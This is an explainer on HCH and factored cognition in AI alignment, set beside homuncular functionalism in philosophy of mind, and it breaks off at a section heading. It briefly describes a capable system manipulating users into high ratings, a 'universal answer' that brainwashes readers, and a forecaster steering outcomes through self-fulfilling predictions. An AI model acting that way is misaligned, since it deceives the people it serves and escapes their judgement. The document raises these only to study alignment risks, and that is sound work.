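# Factored Cognition and HCH as Hierarchies of Homunculi: Do Competence and Values Survive Decomposition?

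## The regress of inner agents and the tree of consulted humans

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that a group can do hard thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks and giving each one to a worker who does not see the whole. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the extreme version of this idea, an imaginary tree of people who each answer a question by putting smaller questions to copies of themselves. Both ideas come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Philosophers of mind have long asked a related question, whether smaller minds inside a person could explain how that person sees and thinks. They call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

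### The little viewer in the head

Vision is the clearest example of the problem with homunculi. Light from a house enters the eye, the lens projects a small picture of the house onto the retina, and nerves carry signals from there to the brain. Adding a viewer in the brain that looks at the picture doesn't explain vision, because looking is what we were trying to explain. If this inner viewer sees the picture the way a person sees a house, it needs its own eye and brain, with a second viewer inside, which needs a third. This is an infinite regress, in which every step requires another of the same kind and none explains how seeing works.

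In *Optics* (1637), Descartes accepted that a picture of the object passes from the eye into the brain, but he warned against thinking that the picture works by resembling the object, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". He held instead that movements in the nerves act directly on the soul, and that nature has arranged for the soul to have the fitting sensation. This stops the regress but leaves the soul's own seeing unexplained.

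Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Homunculus problem* points out that dropping the soul is not enough to escape the regress. If a part of the brain instead watches incoming perceptions the way an air traffic controller watches a radar screen, that part must still interpret what it sees and decide what to do, which is what a theory of the mind is supposed to explain.

The usual way to stop the regress is to make each inner agent less clever than the one it helps to explain. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled defending this strategy thirty years earlier. His model was the AI programmer of the time, who wants a computer to understand questions in English and begins by drawing a flow chart of evaluators, rememberers and overseers, all of which are homunculi. The programmer then breaks each homunculus into several duller ones, and repeats this until those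 at the bottom can only pick the larger of two numbers when told to, which a machine can do. This ends the regress, and philosophers say that the programmer has "discharged" the homunculi. The view that a mind is a team of this kind is called homuncular functionalism.

In 2008 Dennett still thought this was basically right, but he had come to regret calling the team a "committee", because the word suggested a well-run office. That picture fits a computer, where a circuit gets electricity however well it does its job. But he now believed that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. So even a very simple part of a mind can have something like interests of its own. This possibility may matter for HCH, whose parts are whole people.

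### People who consult copies of themselves

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described HCH in 2016. In HCH, a person, H, has a machine that answers each question exactly as H would if H had such a machine. Asking the machine is therefore as good as asking a copy of H who can ask further copies.

Suppose a family of four asks H whether to drive or take the train to a grandmother's birthday. H asks one copy what driving would cost, a second what the train would cost, and a third how long each takes from door to door. The first copy splits its question between two further copies. One looks up the distance, 400 kilometres, and the other finds that the car burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres. That makes 28 litres, and at 1.80 euros a litre the first copy reports "about 50 euros". The second copy reports "120 euros for four tickets",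 and the third reports "five and a half hours by car with stops, four by train". H, who has not looked at a map or a timetable, reads the three answers, decides that ninety minutes less on the road with two small children is worth the extra 70 euros, and tells the family to take the train.

The copies supplied facts, but in the last step H judged how much those facts mattered. Someone else might have read the same three answers and told the family to drive.

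HCH has its own regress to avoid. If H simply forwards the family's question to a copy, and each copy forwards it to the next, nobody ever looks at the timetable. The tree is useful only when the questions get smaller on the way down. In Dennett's team, the agents themselves become less intelligent from level to level, whereas the H who looks up the fuel consumption is just as clever as the H who advises the family.

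Factored cognition is the broader idea, since its workers need not be copies of one person, or people at all. The non-profit Ought, which looked for ways to use machine learning in careful deliberation, turned it into a research project. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. At first, you have 15 minutes and a computer to find out what you can. Then you can also use those 15 minutes to hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes by their own clocks but run so fast that their answers reach you immediately. Finally, each copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on.

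The total thinking time grows quickly with each level. One level of assistants adds 25 hours. Two levels make 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours, more than a full working year. Three levels make just over a million assistants and about 126 working years, all within the original 15 minutes. But nobody in the tree has thought for longer than 15 minutes. Ought's example of a question one person couldn't answer in that time is what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Someone new to the subject could not learn enough in 15 minutes to answer well. Despite the total hours available, it is not obvious that a million such beginners could answer it together, each working on a fragment.

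Ought later moved from human workers towards software. Its September 2022 primer, *Factored Cognition*, teaches readers to write "recipes", programs that break a task into parts and give them to language models.

### Why alignment researchers wanted such a tree

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined alignment, or more exactly intent alignment, as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". Training for this is difficult because developers need a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal could come from. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for a photograph. But nobody can judge a design for a city's transit system by looking it over, and the evidence from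 building it takes years to arrive.

For tasks of this last kind, developers tend to fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is a reasonable sign that a product benefits people until a capable system tries hard to increase it. The system may then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

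Imitation looks safer, because a model that answers as H would should take on H's aims along with H's habits. But it also takes on H's limits, and a model no better than H at planning transit systems does not solve the problem. HCH was attractive because it seemed to ease this trade-off. Christiano offered it as a precise way to define what a person would conclude if they had as much help thinking as they could use. Consulting copies extends H's judgement, while H still chooses every step in the tree. So a system that learned to imitate the whole tree, rather than H alone, might be more capable than H and still have H's aims.

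Nobody can run the whole tree, since it multiplies at every level. Christiano proposed building it one level at a time by alternating two steps. In amplification, H answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of the current model, X, and combining the answers. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)$ for this team of one human and several models. In distillation, X is trained on the team's questions and answers until it can give similar answers quickly and without help. H then works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. At first X answers at random, so H does all the work and X learns to answer only what H can answer unaided. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions by splitting them, and X learns to answer those as well. If all goes well, the final X behaves roughly like an exponentially large team of copies of H, although nobody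 ever assembled more than one level of the team. Ought places its own project within this scheme, which it calls Iterated Distillation and Amplification.

The scheme resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching ahead from its own best guesses and then learning to predict what the search would find. In AlphaZero's training, the rules of the game determined who had won. Iterated amplification has no such external criterion, so what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H splits questions and weighs the replies, as in the decision that ninety minutes were worth 70 euros. Christiano and colleagues intended this, because they wanted X to learn the goal at the same time as the competence.

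They tried the loop on five toy problems. One asks where a given item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. This question can be split by halving the number of shuffles. Finding where an item lands after 32 shuffles becomes a matter of asking where it lands after 16, then where an item starting from that spot lands after 16 more. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers. It also needed far less instruction, using 6,000 to 24,000 calls on H per task, while direct training took tens of millions of worked examples. Reliability fell at each level, because a correct answer to a deeper question depends on correct answers to several shallower ones.

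These results are encouraging for distillation because they show that a model can learn steadily from a target that changes as the model improves. They provide no evidence that people can split up real questions, because the H in the experiments was a short hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues chose problems they already knew how to divide cleanly.

A human H must be able to identify the parts of a large task and do the smallest ones alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates both requirements with the defence of a computer network. It suggests dividing the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways in which the two might interact. One of the smallest parts is deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. A worker who thinks only about servers will not notice an attack that needs both,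 so somebody higher up must think to ask about interactions.

Distillation now looks like the easier of the two steps. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can cheaply recover most or all of a strong model's performance by training a weaker one to imitate its outputs. Success therefore depends mostly on the tree, because a faithful copy of a foolish or misdirected tree would be useless.

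The workers in the tree are all the same H, so the tree can be more intelligent than its workers only because of how they divide questions and combine answers. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic, partly because organisations of people often outperform individuals, and partly because a small gain is enough. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X already has something to learn from. It is unclear whether such small gains keep adding up, or whether some problems require one mind to hold a great deal in view at once.

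Christiano and colleagues counted it an advantage that copies of X train only to solve the problem in front of them, so the team avoids the politics and conflicting preferences of a human office. Dennett had also pictured the brain as a cooperative bureaucracy, but he later changed his mind. Even if every worker in the tree means well, each sees only a fragment of the problem, so it takes a further argument to show that the whole tree does what H would want.

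## When smaller minds can explain a larger one

Before Dennett, psychologists and philosophers had worked since the early 1960s on the idea that a team of less intelligent agents could explain a mind. They were studying brains, not trees of people, and wanted to know when positing a little man in the head helps to explain something and when it only hides the problem.

### Little men as placeholders

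The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi in 1961. His main argument, quoted in Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), was that a regress begins only "if we try to make the homunculus do everything". Each homunculus could contain a smaller one, provided that each did something the next one in did not. If a mind has twenty functions and every inner agent has at least one fewer than the agent around it, the nesting must stop within twenty steps.

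That ends the regress, but it doesn't guarantee an explanation. Someone could separate out seeing, remembering and speaking, and leave a central agent whose only function is to make good decisions. That agent would still contain most of the intelligence that needed explaining. The AI pioneer Allen Newell, whom Nizami also quotes, observed in 1980 that many psychological models still contained such an agent, called the "executive".

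*The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) tells a deliberately silly story about a little man in the head who keeps a library. When the person wants to tie a shoe, the little man takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and pushes a button with that label. Wheels, levers and hydraulics then move the hand. He continues through the instructions until he reads the word "end", then returns the book to the shelf.

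Fodor meant this as the outline of a real explanation, though it resembles the viewer in the head, because the book lists the steps of tying a shoe and those steps explain how it is done. The little man is a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply the instructions. Including him openly marks what psychologists cannot yet account for. They can also reduce what he has to do. In Fodor's expanded version, the little man telephones a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. Some of the foreman's workers search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace, and others bend and straighten the fingers.

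Fodor argued that the library's pamphlet on speaking Latin must also serve for speaking Latin well. If speaking it well required separate instructions, following those instructions well would require a third set, and so on without end. Someone who speaks Latin well does the same thing as someone who speaks it badly, only better. So the library has no pamphlet called *Being Intelligent*, and it would be a mistake to look for a little man whose job is to be intelligent. If the story is right, intelligence lies in how well the ordinary jobs get done.

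The philosopher Robert Cummins named the general method functional analysis. *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000) explains that to analyse a capacity is to break it down into less problematic capacities that together amount to it when exercised in an order that a flow chart could specify. On an assembly line, for instance, unskilled workers who each do one simple task can together build a product that none of them could build alone. The less problematic capacities need not belong to separate physical parts. A person who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper multiplies 2 by 7, and later adds the 5 of 54 to the 1 of 810 to reach 864, but these are capacities of the whole person and not, as far as anyone knows, of separate parts of the brain.

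Cummins also proposed, as a rough measure, that an analysis explains more when the smaller capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and when they differ from it in kind. The less sophisticated they are, the more elaborate their organisation has to be to produce the original capacity.

### Three conditions and the reason for them

Figdor (2018), in *The fallacy of the homuncular fallacy*, rejects homuncular functionalism but states its demands clearly. Its defenders explain a capacity of a whole by the capacities of its parts, on three conditions:

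1. The parts' capacities are distinct from the capacity they explain.
2. They are simpler than it, in the sense of taking less intelligence.
3. Still simpler capacities explain the parts' capacities in turn, level by level, until no intelligence is left.

A theory that completes this process has discharged its homunculi. The philosopher William Lycan summed up the first two conditions by saying that homunculi are useful as long as they do not "simply parrot" the abilities they are meant to explain.

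The conditions are needed because a part with the same capacity as the whole seems to explain nothing, which is the trouble with the viewer in the head. Molière mocked a similar mistake in doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. In a 1975 paper that Figdor cites, Dennett similarly argued that a theory of intelligence begs the question if its most basic parts have to perform tasks that require intelligence.

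### A face recogniser, taken apart

In a 1987 book, Lycan worked through the example of an imaginary device for recognising faces, which Johnson (2009) retells in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*. Lycan used the device only to show what a complete decomposition would look like, and did not believe that the brain works this way.

The face recogniser consists of homunculi one level down, none of which can recognise a face. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in left profile, in right profile or straight ahead. An analyser uses this to turn the relevant features into a code. A librarian compares the code with others in memory and, on finding a match, reads its name tag. A public relations officer sends the name to a motor routine, which says it aloud.

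On the next level, the analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which gives each square a binary code. The scanner in turn consists of a light meter and a component that outputs 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The light meter works because certain chemicals react to light, and that reaction requires no knowledge of faces.

The librarian can be broken down in a similar way, though it seems to need more intelligence than the analyser. Suppose the grid has 100 squares, so that each face in memory is a row of 100 digits. One clerk checks whether two digits match, another counts the matches, and another picks the larger of two totals. If the new face matches Aunt Vera's code in 91 squares and the neighbour's in 64, the device outputs "Vera". A simple circuit can replace all these clerks.

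The clerk who picks the larger total needs little intelligence because others have already done most of the interpretation. Dennett made this point about vision in a passage that Nizami quotes. Interpreting the raw pattern of light on the retina takes sophistication, but someone who receives only the numbers 91 and 64 needs hardly any.

But a person can recognise Aunt Vera in a hat or in bad light, and this device could not, because too many squares would change. The decomposition reaches a mechanism, but one that explains a poorer capacity than people have. The philosopher Joseph Margolis insisted in 1980 that Dennett's programme made sense only if the small capacities added up to those of a conscious person "without remainder". Such a remainder is easy to miss, because someone who takes a task apart may describe an easier task without noticing.

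Johnson makes a different objection, about how the descent ends. Lycan thought of each homunculus as a physical thing made of smaller physical things, as a cell is made of molecules. Johnson instead compares a psychological capacity to a carrier of hereditary information, which is a stretch of DNA under another description rather than a larger thing composed of DNA. On this view, a theorist can't get from tasks to neurons just by splitting the tasks further, and must at some point stop and identify the physical thing that does the job. Cummins likewise held that an analysis must end in capacities that can be explained by how the system is built. A flow chart can therefore leave its homunculi undischarged however finely it divides the tasks.

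### Do the parts have to be duller?

Margolis also saw no reason to insist that the explaining parts be "stupider" than the whole. According to Figdor, Margolis's example was Freud, who explained both simple and complicated behaviour by a complicated unconscious. Many people have rejected Freud's theory, but for reasons other than how intelligent it makes the unconscious.

In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished between tokens, which are particular events, and types, which are kinds of event. In Sober's view, a smart homunculus may explain why I now see the page in front of me, which is a token, but it cannot explain what seeing is, which is a type. Similarly, a hidden wish in the Freudian unconscious might explain why a man forgot his brother-in-law's name at dinner, but not how anything can have wishes. So Margolis is right that clever parts can explain a great deal, but they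 cannot explain cleverness itself, which is what the homuncular functionalists wanted to explain.

Margolis's more serious objection was that breaking homunculi into stupider ones never gets rid of them. Nizami quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to reduce intentional states, which have a purpose or are about something, to non-intentional ones. Nizami agrees, and adds that even the stupidest homunculus is still a little person, because even picking the larger of two numbers is something a whole human being does.

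Nizami's addition is weak, because saying that a mechanism "picks" something does not imply that there is a person inside it. A pair of scales picks the heavier of two weights. Nizami also argues that a homunculus is by definition as capable as its host, but a definition cannot show that the less capable agents Attneave and Dennett proposed are impossible. Margolis's own point is harder to answer. Even if a circuit outputs "Vera" at the right moment, that does not explain what makes its zeros and ones about her. A theory could meet all three conditions for everything a mind can do and still not explain this.

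### When parts and wholes do the same thing

Figdor challenges the reason behind the conditions, arguing that scientists constantly ascribe the same capacity to a whole and to its parts without harm. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. The rotation example comes from Sober, who thought that explanations with homunculi seem empty because people move from tokens (particular instances of a capacity) to types (the capacity in general), not because whole and part do the same thing. Someone might still want to know what all rotating things have in common, but that is no reason to deny that both planets and nuclei rotate.

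Psychologists do the same with mental capacities. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of learning in which the learner keeps correcting its predictions. They had data from animals to go on, but suggested that the model might also fit groups of neurons, and twenty years later other researchers used it to simulate real neural activity. Figdor's main example is the drift-diffusion model of simple choices, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Suppose somebody has to say whether a blurry picture shows a face or a house. In the simplest version of the model, a running total of evidence, $x$, starts at zero and changes from moment to moment by

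$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

where $v$ is the average strength of the evidence, $s$ is the amount of noise and $dW$ is a small random step. If the picture is a face, $x$ tends to drift upwards. The person answers "face" when $x$ reaches a threshold $a$, and "house" when it reaches $-a$. The chance of a wrong answer is $1/(1+e^{2va/s^2})$. With $v$ and $s$ both equal to 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts errors from about 12% to about 2%, but the average decision takes two and a half times as long. People show the same trade-off when an experimenter tells them to be quick or to be careful.

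Researchers have since used the model to study decisions in fruit flies with a genetic flaw. Nobody knew beforehand whether the equations would fit flies. Figdor thinks the great merit of such models is that they let us test whether something makes decisions without first asking whether it resembles a person. If a group of neurons passes the test, it makes decisions, just as a nucleus rotates.

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would call this nonsense. In 2003 they accused neuroscientists of confusing parts with wholes, which they called the "mereological fallacy". They argued that words like "decide" and "remember" apply to people, and that their meaning rules out applying them to a piece of a brain, much as it would be odd to say that an engine flies because the aeroplane does. Dennett replied that such words credit the parts only with "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo"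 versions of the capacities. Figdor thinks this reply is too convenient, because a theorist who can always say that a part's memory isn't real memory never has to give up the theory, whatever scientists discover.

A defender of the conditions can respond to that charge by saying exactly what the part cannot do. The neurons may be able to select only "face" or "house", while the person can also ask for a sharper picture or refuse to answer. An experiment could refute this claim that the part can do less than the person.

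The defender can also question the physical examples. A planet and its nuclei share the capacity to spin, but the nuclei's spins hardly explain the planet's. They point in all directions and almost cancel out, and the planet turns because the gas and dust it formed from were already turning. The string's molecules do contribute to its vibration, but to understand the vibration we also need to know that tension pulls each stretch of the string back into line and links it to the neighbouring stretches.

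Figdor concedes that an explanation is incomplete if it repeats a capacity at the level of the parts, but denies that it is circular, because someone can go on to explain how the parts do it. This seems right. The defender's best reply is that the drift-diffusion model makes deciding less mysterious because it breaks a decision into adding up evidence and checking the total against a threshold, and a machine can do both. That is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, with parts that are distinct from deciding and much simpler. Ratcliff's equations explain deciding without assuming a decider, so finding deciders at several levels afterwards does no harm.

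The conditions are therefore somewhat too strict. The same verb can describe the tasks at every level, as long as the tasks get smaller and the smallest ones don't need the capacity at all. For example, long multiplication relies on multiplying single digits, but a child can look up those products in a table of 100 entries without multiplying anything. A theory of intelligence still cannot repeat the capacity at every level without ever explaining how anything exercises it.

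### What a decomposition has to show

A decomposition explains a capacity only if its written instructions leave the workers little to figure out. A box in the flow chart labeled "compare these two digits" meets this test, but one labeled "decide what matters here" leaves the worker almost everything to figure out, so it hasn't explained anything yet. The pieces must also add up to the whole capacity, including how it copes with difficult conditions such as hats and bad light.

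Passing this test shows that intelligence could work in a certain way, not that it works that way in people. Cummins compares two multiplying machines. One uses the method children learn at school, and the other adds the same number over and over. Both give correct products, but the adding machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the school method takes about as long for either, since both numbers have two digits. Side effects like this can show which method a system uses even when both methods give the same answers.

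Because dull workers depend so heavily on the flow chart, a theory also has to explain where the flow chart comes from. Nizami quotes the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg's remark that the interesting work in computing, such as planning and debugging, happens in the programmer's mind, so that "the programmer is the homunculus". This is not a serious problem for a fixed task. An assembly line runs without the engineer who designed it, and Lycan could credit natural selection with designing the brain. But intelligent people also deal with problems that nobody has prepared them for, and then something has to divide up the work on the spot. If a clever agent inside the system does that, a theory of the system's intelligence still has to explain that agent.

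## HCH defined exactly

HCH puts such an agent at every node of the tree, since each copy of H decides how to divide the question it receives. The informal description of the tree leaves more unspecified than it seems to, so it helps to define the tree exactly before asking whether these copies are homunculi.

Christiano posted his definition, *Humans Consulting HCH*, in January 2016 and again in 2018. As an equation, it is

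$$\mathrm{HCH}(q) = H(q, \mathrm{HCH})$$

Here $q$ is a question. $H(q, M)$ is the answer H gives to $q$ when free to put questions to a machine $M$, which can be any machine that turns questions into answers. HCH is the machine we want to define. Because it appears on both sides, the equation is not a recipe for computing HCH. It is a condition that a machine either meets or fails. To meet it, the machine must answer every question just as H would with that same machine on the desk. (If H's answers vary from one occasion to the next, $\mathrm{HCH}(q)$ is a probability distribution over answers.)

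*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, meaning that amplification leaves it unchanged. If a model X is already HCH, then H consulting several copies of X gives exactly the same answers as X alone.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a worked example. Someone asks H for 351 × 5,019. H asks the machine for 300 × 5,019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950. H then asks for the sum of these two numbers and 5,019, and passes on the reply, 1,761,669. Each of the machine's replies comes from another copy of H, who may have split the question further.

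### Too many solutions

Suppose instead that H forwards every question unchanged and repeats the answer it gets back. Then $H(q, M) = M(q)$, and the equation becomes $\mathrm{HCH}(q) = \mathrm{HCH}(q)$. Every machine satisfies this, including one that gives the same answer to every question. So if H only passes questions on, nobody does any work on them, and the equation no longer defines a unique machine.

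The same thing can happen when H does some work at every step. Suppose H is asked for a distance in kilometres, and H asks the machine for it in miles and converts the answer. When asked for miles, H asks the machine for kilometres and converts. A machine that gives the distance to the grandmother's house as 400 kilometres or 249 miles satisfies the equation, but so does one that gives it as 10 kilometres or 6.2 miles.

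Other habits leave almost no solution. If H asks the machine the same yes-or-no question H was asked and then reports the opposite, no machine with a fixed answer is consistent, only one that answers "yes" at random half the time. *Epistemology of HCH* mentions a formal model of HCH by the researcher Abram Demski, which uses randomised machines to handle such self-reference.

A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, raised the more worrying possibility of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same answer to any question. A machine that always produced this text would be imitating H correctly, because H would read the text and then repeat it. Christiano conceded that if the questions are not well-founded, the equation has a whole class of solutions even for one particular H. If one of them is bad, he replied, somebody has to rule it out, and he would not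 count on a method "magically finding the answer".

"Well-founded" means that the questions are ordered by size so that nobody can keep moving to smaller ones forever. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, suggested that H should only ask the machine questions smaller than the one H received. With this rule the equation has exactly one solution. To see why there can't be two, suppose that two different machines both satisfied it. Among the questions on which they disagree, there is a $q$ such that they agree on every smaller question. To answer $q$, H asks only smaller questions, so H gets the same replies from both machines and gives the same answer. The machines therefore agree on $q$, which is a contradiction.

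The rule also helps against the universal answer. H answers the smallest questions without consulting anything, so the brainwashing text can no longer be in the tree just because it is already there, and some copy of H would have to come up with it. But if one did, the rule would not stop the text from spreading upwards.

It is less clear what "smaller" should mean. In Ought's example, the final sum has more digits than the original multiplication and counts as smaller only because there is no multiplying left to do. Questions like whether to take the train have no ready-made order by size. Vaniver, replying to Kennaway, proposed some practical substitutes. H could send each sub-question with a number showing how far the original has been divided, or with the whole chain of questions above it, so that a copy can notice a loop. A copy could also report that it made no progress.

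Ought describes a stricter version in which every question comes with a budget of calls. H gives each sub-question part of the budget and gets back whatever the copy doesn't use. Every call uses some of the budget, so the process has to stop. But H can still use the budget badly. For example, the copies converting between kilometres and miles would run out of calls and have to guess or say "I don't know".

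Ought treats HCH as the limiting case in which the budget is unbounded. This works if H asks only smaller questions, because the answer to any given question stops changing once the budget is large enough. It fails for the H who always reports the opposite of the answer they receive. If this H says "yes" when unaided, then H with one level of help says "no", H with two levels says "yes", and the answer never settles.

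The choice among solutions also matters for training. A developer who trains a model to agree with H assisted by that model is looking for a solution of the equation, and training could in principle end at any of them. If H only ever asks smaller questions, there is only one solution, but a real person may break that rule without noticing.

Forecasters face a similar problem when people act on their forecasts. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. An announced forecast of 10% would be correct because it would keep investors away, and one of 90% would be correct because it would attract them. A system that can choose between these forecasts has power over what happens, even if it only makes predictions.

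Heitzig's solution is for the system to report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The system reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the set or any part of it. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists, so the system has nothing left to choose. In simple cases, the set is a range from the chance of success with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasts would settle on. This is a vaguer answer than a single probability. Heitzig doesn't discuss HCH, whose answers are texts rather than probabilities, but a comparable rule would be to treat any answer that depends on itself as blank. Both distances to the grandmother's house would then be blank.

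### How big is the tree?

Even when the questions are of the right kind, "HCH" refers to a family of trees. Rafael Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, gives it two parameters, the human $h$ and the time $t$ that each copy has to think. To define a finite tree, we also need to specify how many questions each copy may ask and how many levels the tree has.

The choice of human affects the whole tree because H's habits determine how questions are split and what counts as a good answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* says that HCH's alignment depends on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow.

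In the ideal version, H's time limit excludes the time spent waiting for the copies. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the time limit of the person at the top. Ought points out that real people would get extra time to think while they wait, so it prefers to have a new worker take over whenever replies arrive. The new worker has only the notes in the workspace, so anything the previous worker understood but didn't write down is lost.

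In the comments, cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine the hardest problem that a tree of definite size could solve. Each person would have one day and ten questions, and there would be ten levels in all. One person at the top consults ten, who consult a hundred, and so on down to a billion people at the bottom:

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111$$

That many person-days is about three million person-years. Nine tenths of the work happens on the bottom level, where nobody can ask for help. With five questions each instead of ten, the total falls to about 6,700 person-years. With ten questions each and an eleventh level, the tree would need more people than are now alive.

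Christiano guessed that the ten-level tree is "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members can use pointers, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not answer this in the thread.

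Three million person-years is likely more work than all the mathematicians and physicists between Newton and Einstein put in, so the total amount of work is probably enough. But those people spent years learning their subject and could read each other's books. In the tree, a person who receives a question about curved spacetime has one day to learn what the terms mean and answer it. Christiano's guess therefore depends on whether someone can break general relativity into a billion questions that a newcomer can deal with in a day, and he gave no example of such a question.

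### Versions that someone could build

Perfect imitation of a human is out of reach, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that use an imperfect component at every node:

- $\mathrm{HCH}^P$ uses a prediction algorithm, P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting $\mathrm{HCH}^P$.
- $\text{max-HCH}^A$ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, A, which learns by trial and error to get high scores. A looks for the output that a human would rate most highly after consulting $\text{max-HCH}^A$.
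- $\mathrm{HCH}^{\text{market}}$ uses a market, in which traders bet on what a human will say after consulting $\mathrm{HCH}^{\text{market}}$.

$\mathrm{HCH}^P$ is different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P would have to estimate the ideal tree's answer. In $\mathrm{HCH}^P$, P only predicts the answer of one person using a fallible machine, including any mistakes the machine causes. Suppose $\mathrm{HCH}^P$ wrongly puts the grandmother's house 300 kilometres away. Then the correct prediction one level up is that H will report a petrol cost of about 38 euros, even though the ideal tree's answer would be 50. Christiano expected $\mathrm{HCH}^P$ to make generally worse predictions than P's direct guess about HCH, but to be easier to implement.

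Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of the definition, explains the corresponding trade-off for the maximiser. An algorithm that maximised the score HCH itself would give seems much more likely to choose good actions than $\text{max-HCH}^A$. But nobody can find out what score HCH would give, so developers have no feedback to train that algorithm on. They can give a real person access to the current machine and record the score that person gives.

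None of these versions can be more capable than the component it uses. Christiano's intuition was that the maximiser could probably be as capable as its learning algorithm, and that the predictor and the market probably could not match theirs. One possible reason is that the human in $\text{max-HCH}^A$ only has to recognise a good answer, not write it. He also saw a tension between capability and keeping to H's judgement, because a more guarded human uses less of the machine's output.

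These versions are still ideals in one respect, because each refers to itself, as HCH does. Harth suggests approaching $\mathrm{HCH}^P$ in stages, starting with P's prediction of an unaided human and adding one level of consultation at a time. Each stage takes another round of training, so a developer can only approximate $\mathrm{HCH}^P$.

### Pointers and helpers that remember

In the tree described so far, a copy of H gets one question, returns one answer and then disappears. Everything it needs to know has to fit into the question. People now call this version weak HCH because Christiano later proposed strong HCH, in which the copies can exchange much more.

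Pointers are one addition to the plain tree. Ought notes that without them, a worker can't even begin to sort a list of a million items, because the list doesn't fit into a message a person could read. With pointers, the worker receives a request to sort "#1", where #1 stands for the list. The worker can open #1 and look at part of it, or pass it to another copy without opening it. A book can be represented as one visible sentence followed by a pointer to the rest, which opens to show the next sentence and another pointer.

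Pointers can also refer to other workers. Suppose H asks a copy for the size of an American football field, then wants the size of a soccer field. In the plain tree, H has to start again with a new copy and explain the context. In strong HCH, the first reply comes with a pointer to the copy as it was after answering, which H can use to send a follow-up. H can also send two different follow-ups from that same point, and neither affects the other. H can pass these pointers on too, for instance by asking one copy to make two others debate a question and report their arguments.

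Because nobody can return a real person to an earlier state of mind, Ought instead saves the workspace and shows it to a new worker, who has to reconstruct the earlier worker's thinking from the notes.

The additions make the tree more flexible but weaken its connection to factored cognition. If a helper remembers earlier exchanges, H could send every question to that one helper and let it build an understanding of the whole problem. This might produce useful results, but mostly not by splitting the problem up.

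### What people use HCH for

Discussions of HCH often go wrong because the participants are using it for different purposes. *Epistemology of HCH* separates three of them.

Christiano originally meant HCH to define a person's "enlightened judgment". Nobody can observe such a judgment directly, so we test HCH against our intuitions about what it would be like. For example, it should draw on many perspectives, and it should change only when new information comes in. HCH does well on the second, since consulting it again changes nothing. It may do worse on the intuition that an enlightened judgment about a question should at least answer it. The researcher Joe Collman argued that if the judge in a debate between AI systems cared only about doing the most good, they might favour vital information over an answer to the question. *Epistemology of HCH* extends this argument to an altruistic H, who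 might reply to a question about train times with a cure for cancer.

HCH can also serve as part of an alignment scheme, as a target that developers try to approximate. Coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal, sets a goal for AI, which is to do what people would want if they knew all the facts and had time to think them through. HCH adds a structure that developers can imitate. Someone who uses HCH this way assumes that its answers are the ones we want, and asks how closely a real system can approach it and what that would require. Ought's experiments with human workers are part of this approach. They can show how well a small tree performs, but not whether a large one would share H's values.

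To prove results about HCH as a model of computation, theorists replace the human with an idealised computer program. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* reports that if this program can do any polynomial-time calculation, plain HCH can solve every problem solvable in exponential time, and strong HCH can solve every problem that a computer can decide at all. The program in these proofs never misreads a question or gets tired, and the theorist writes its instructions for splitting each problem in advance. A human H would have to work out how to split the problem, often after seeing only a small piece of it.

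## Factored cognition and the worker who sees only a fragment

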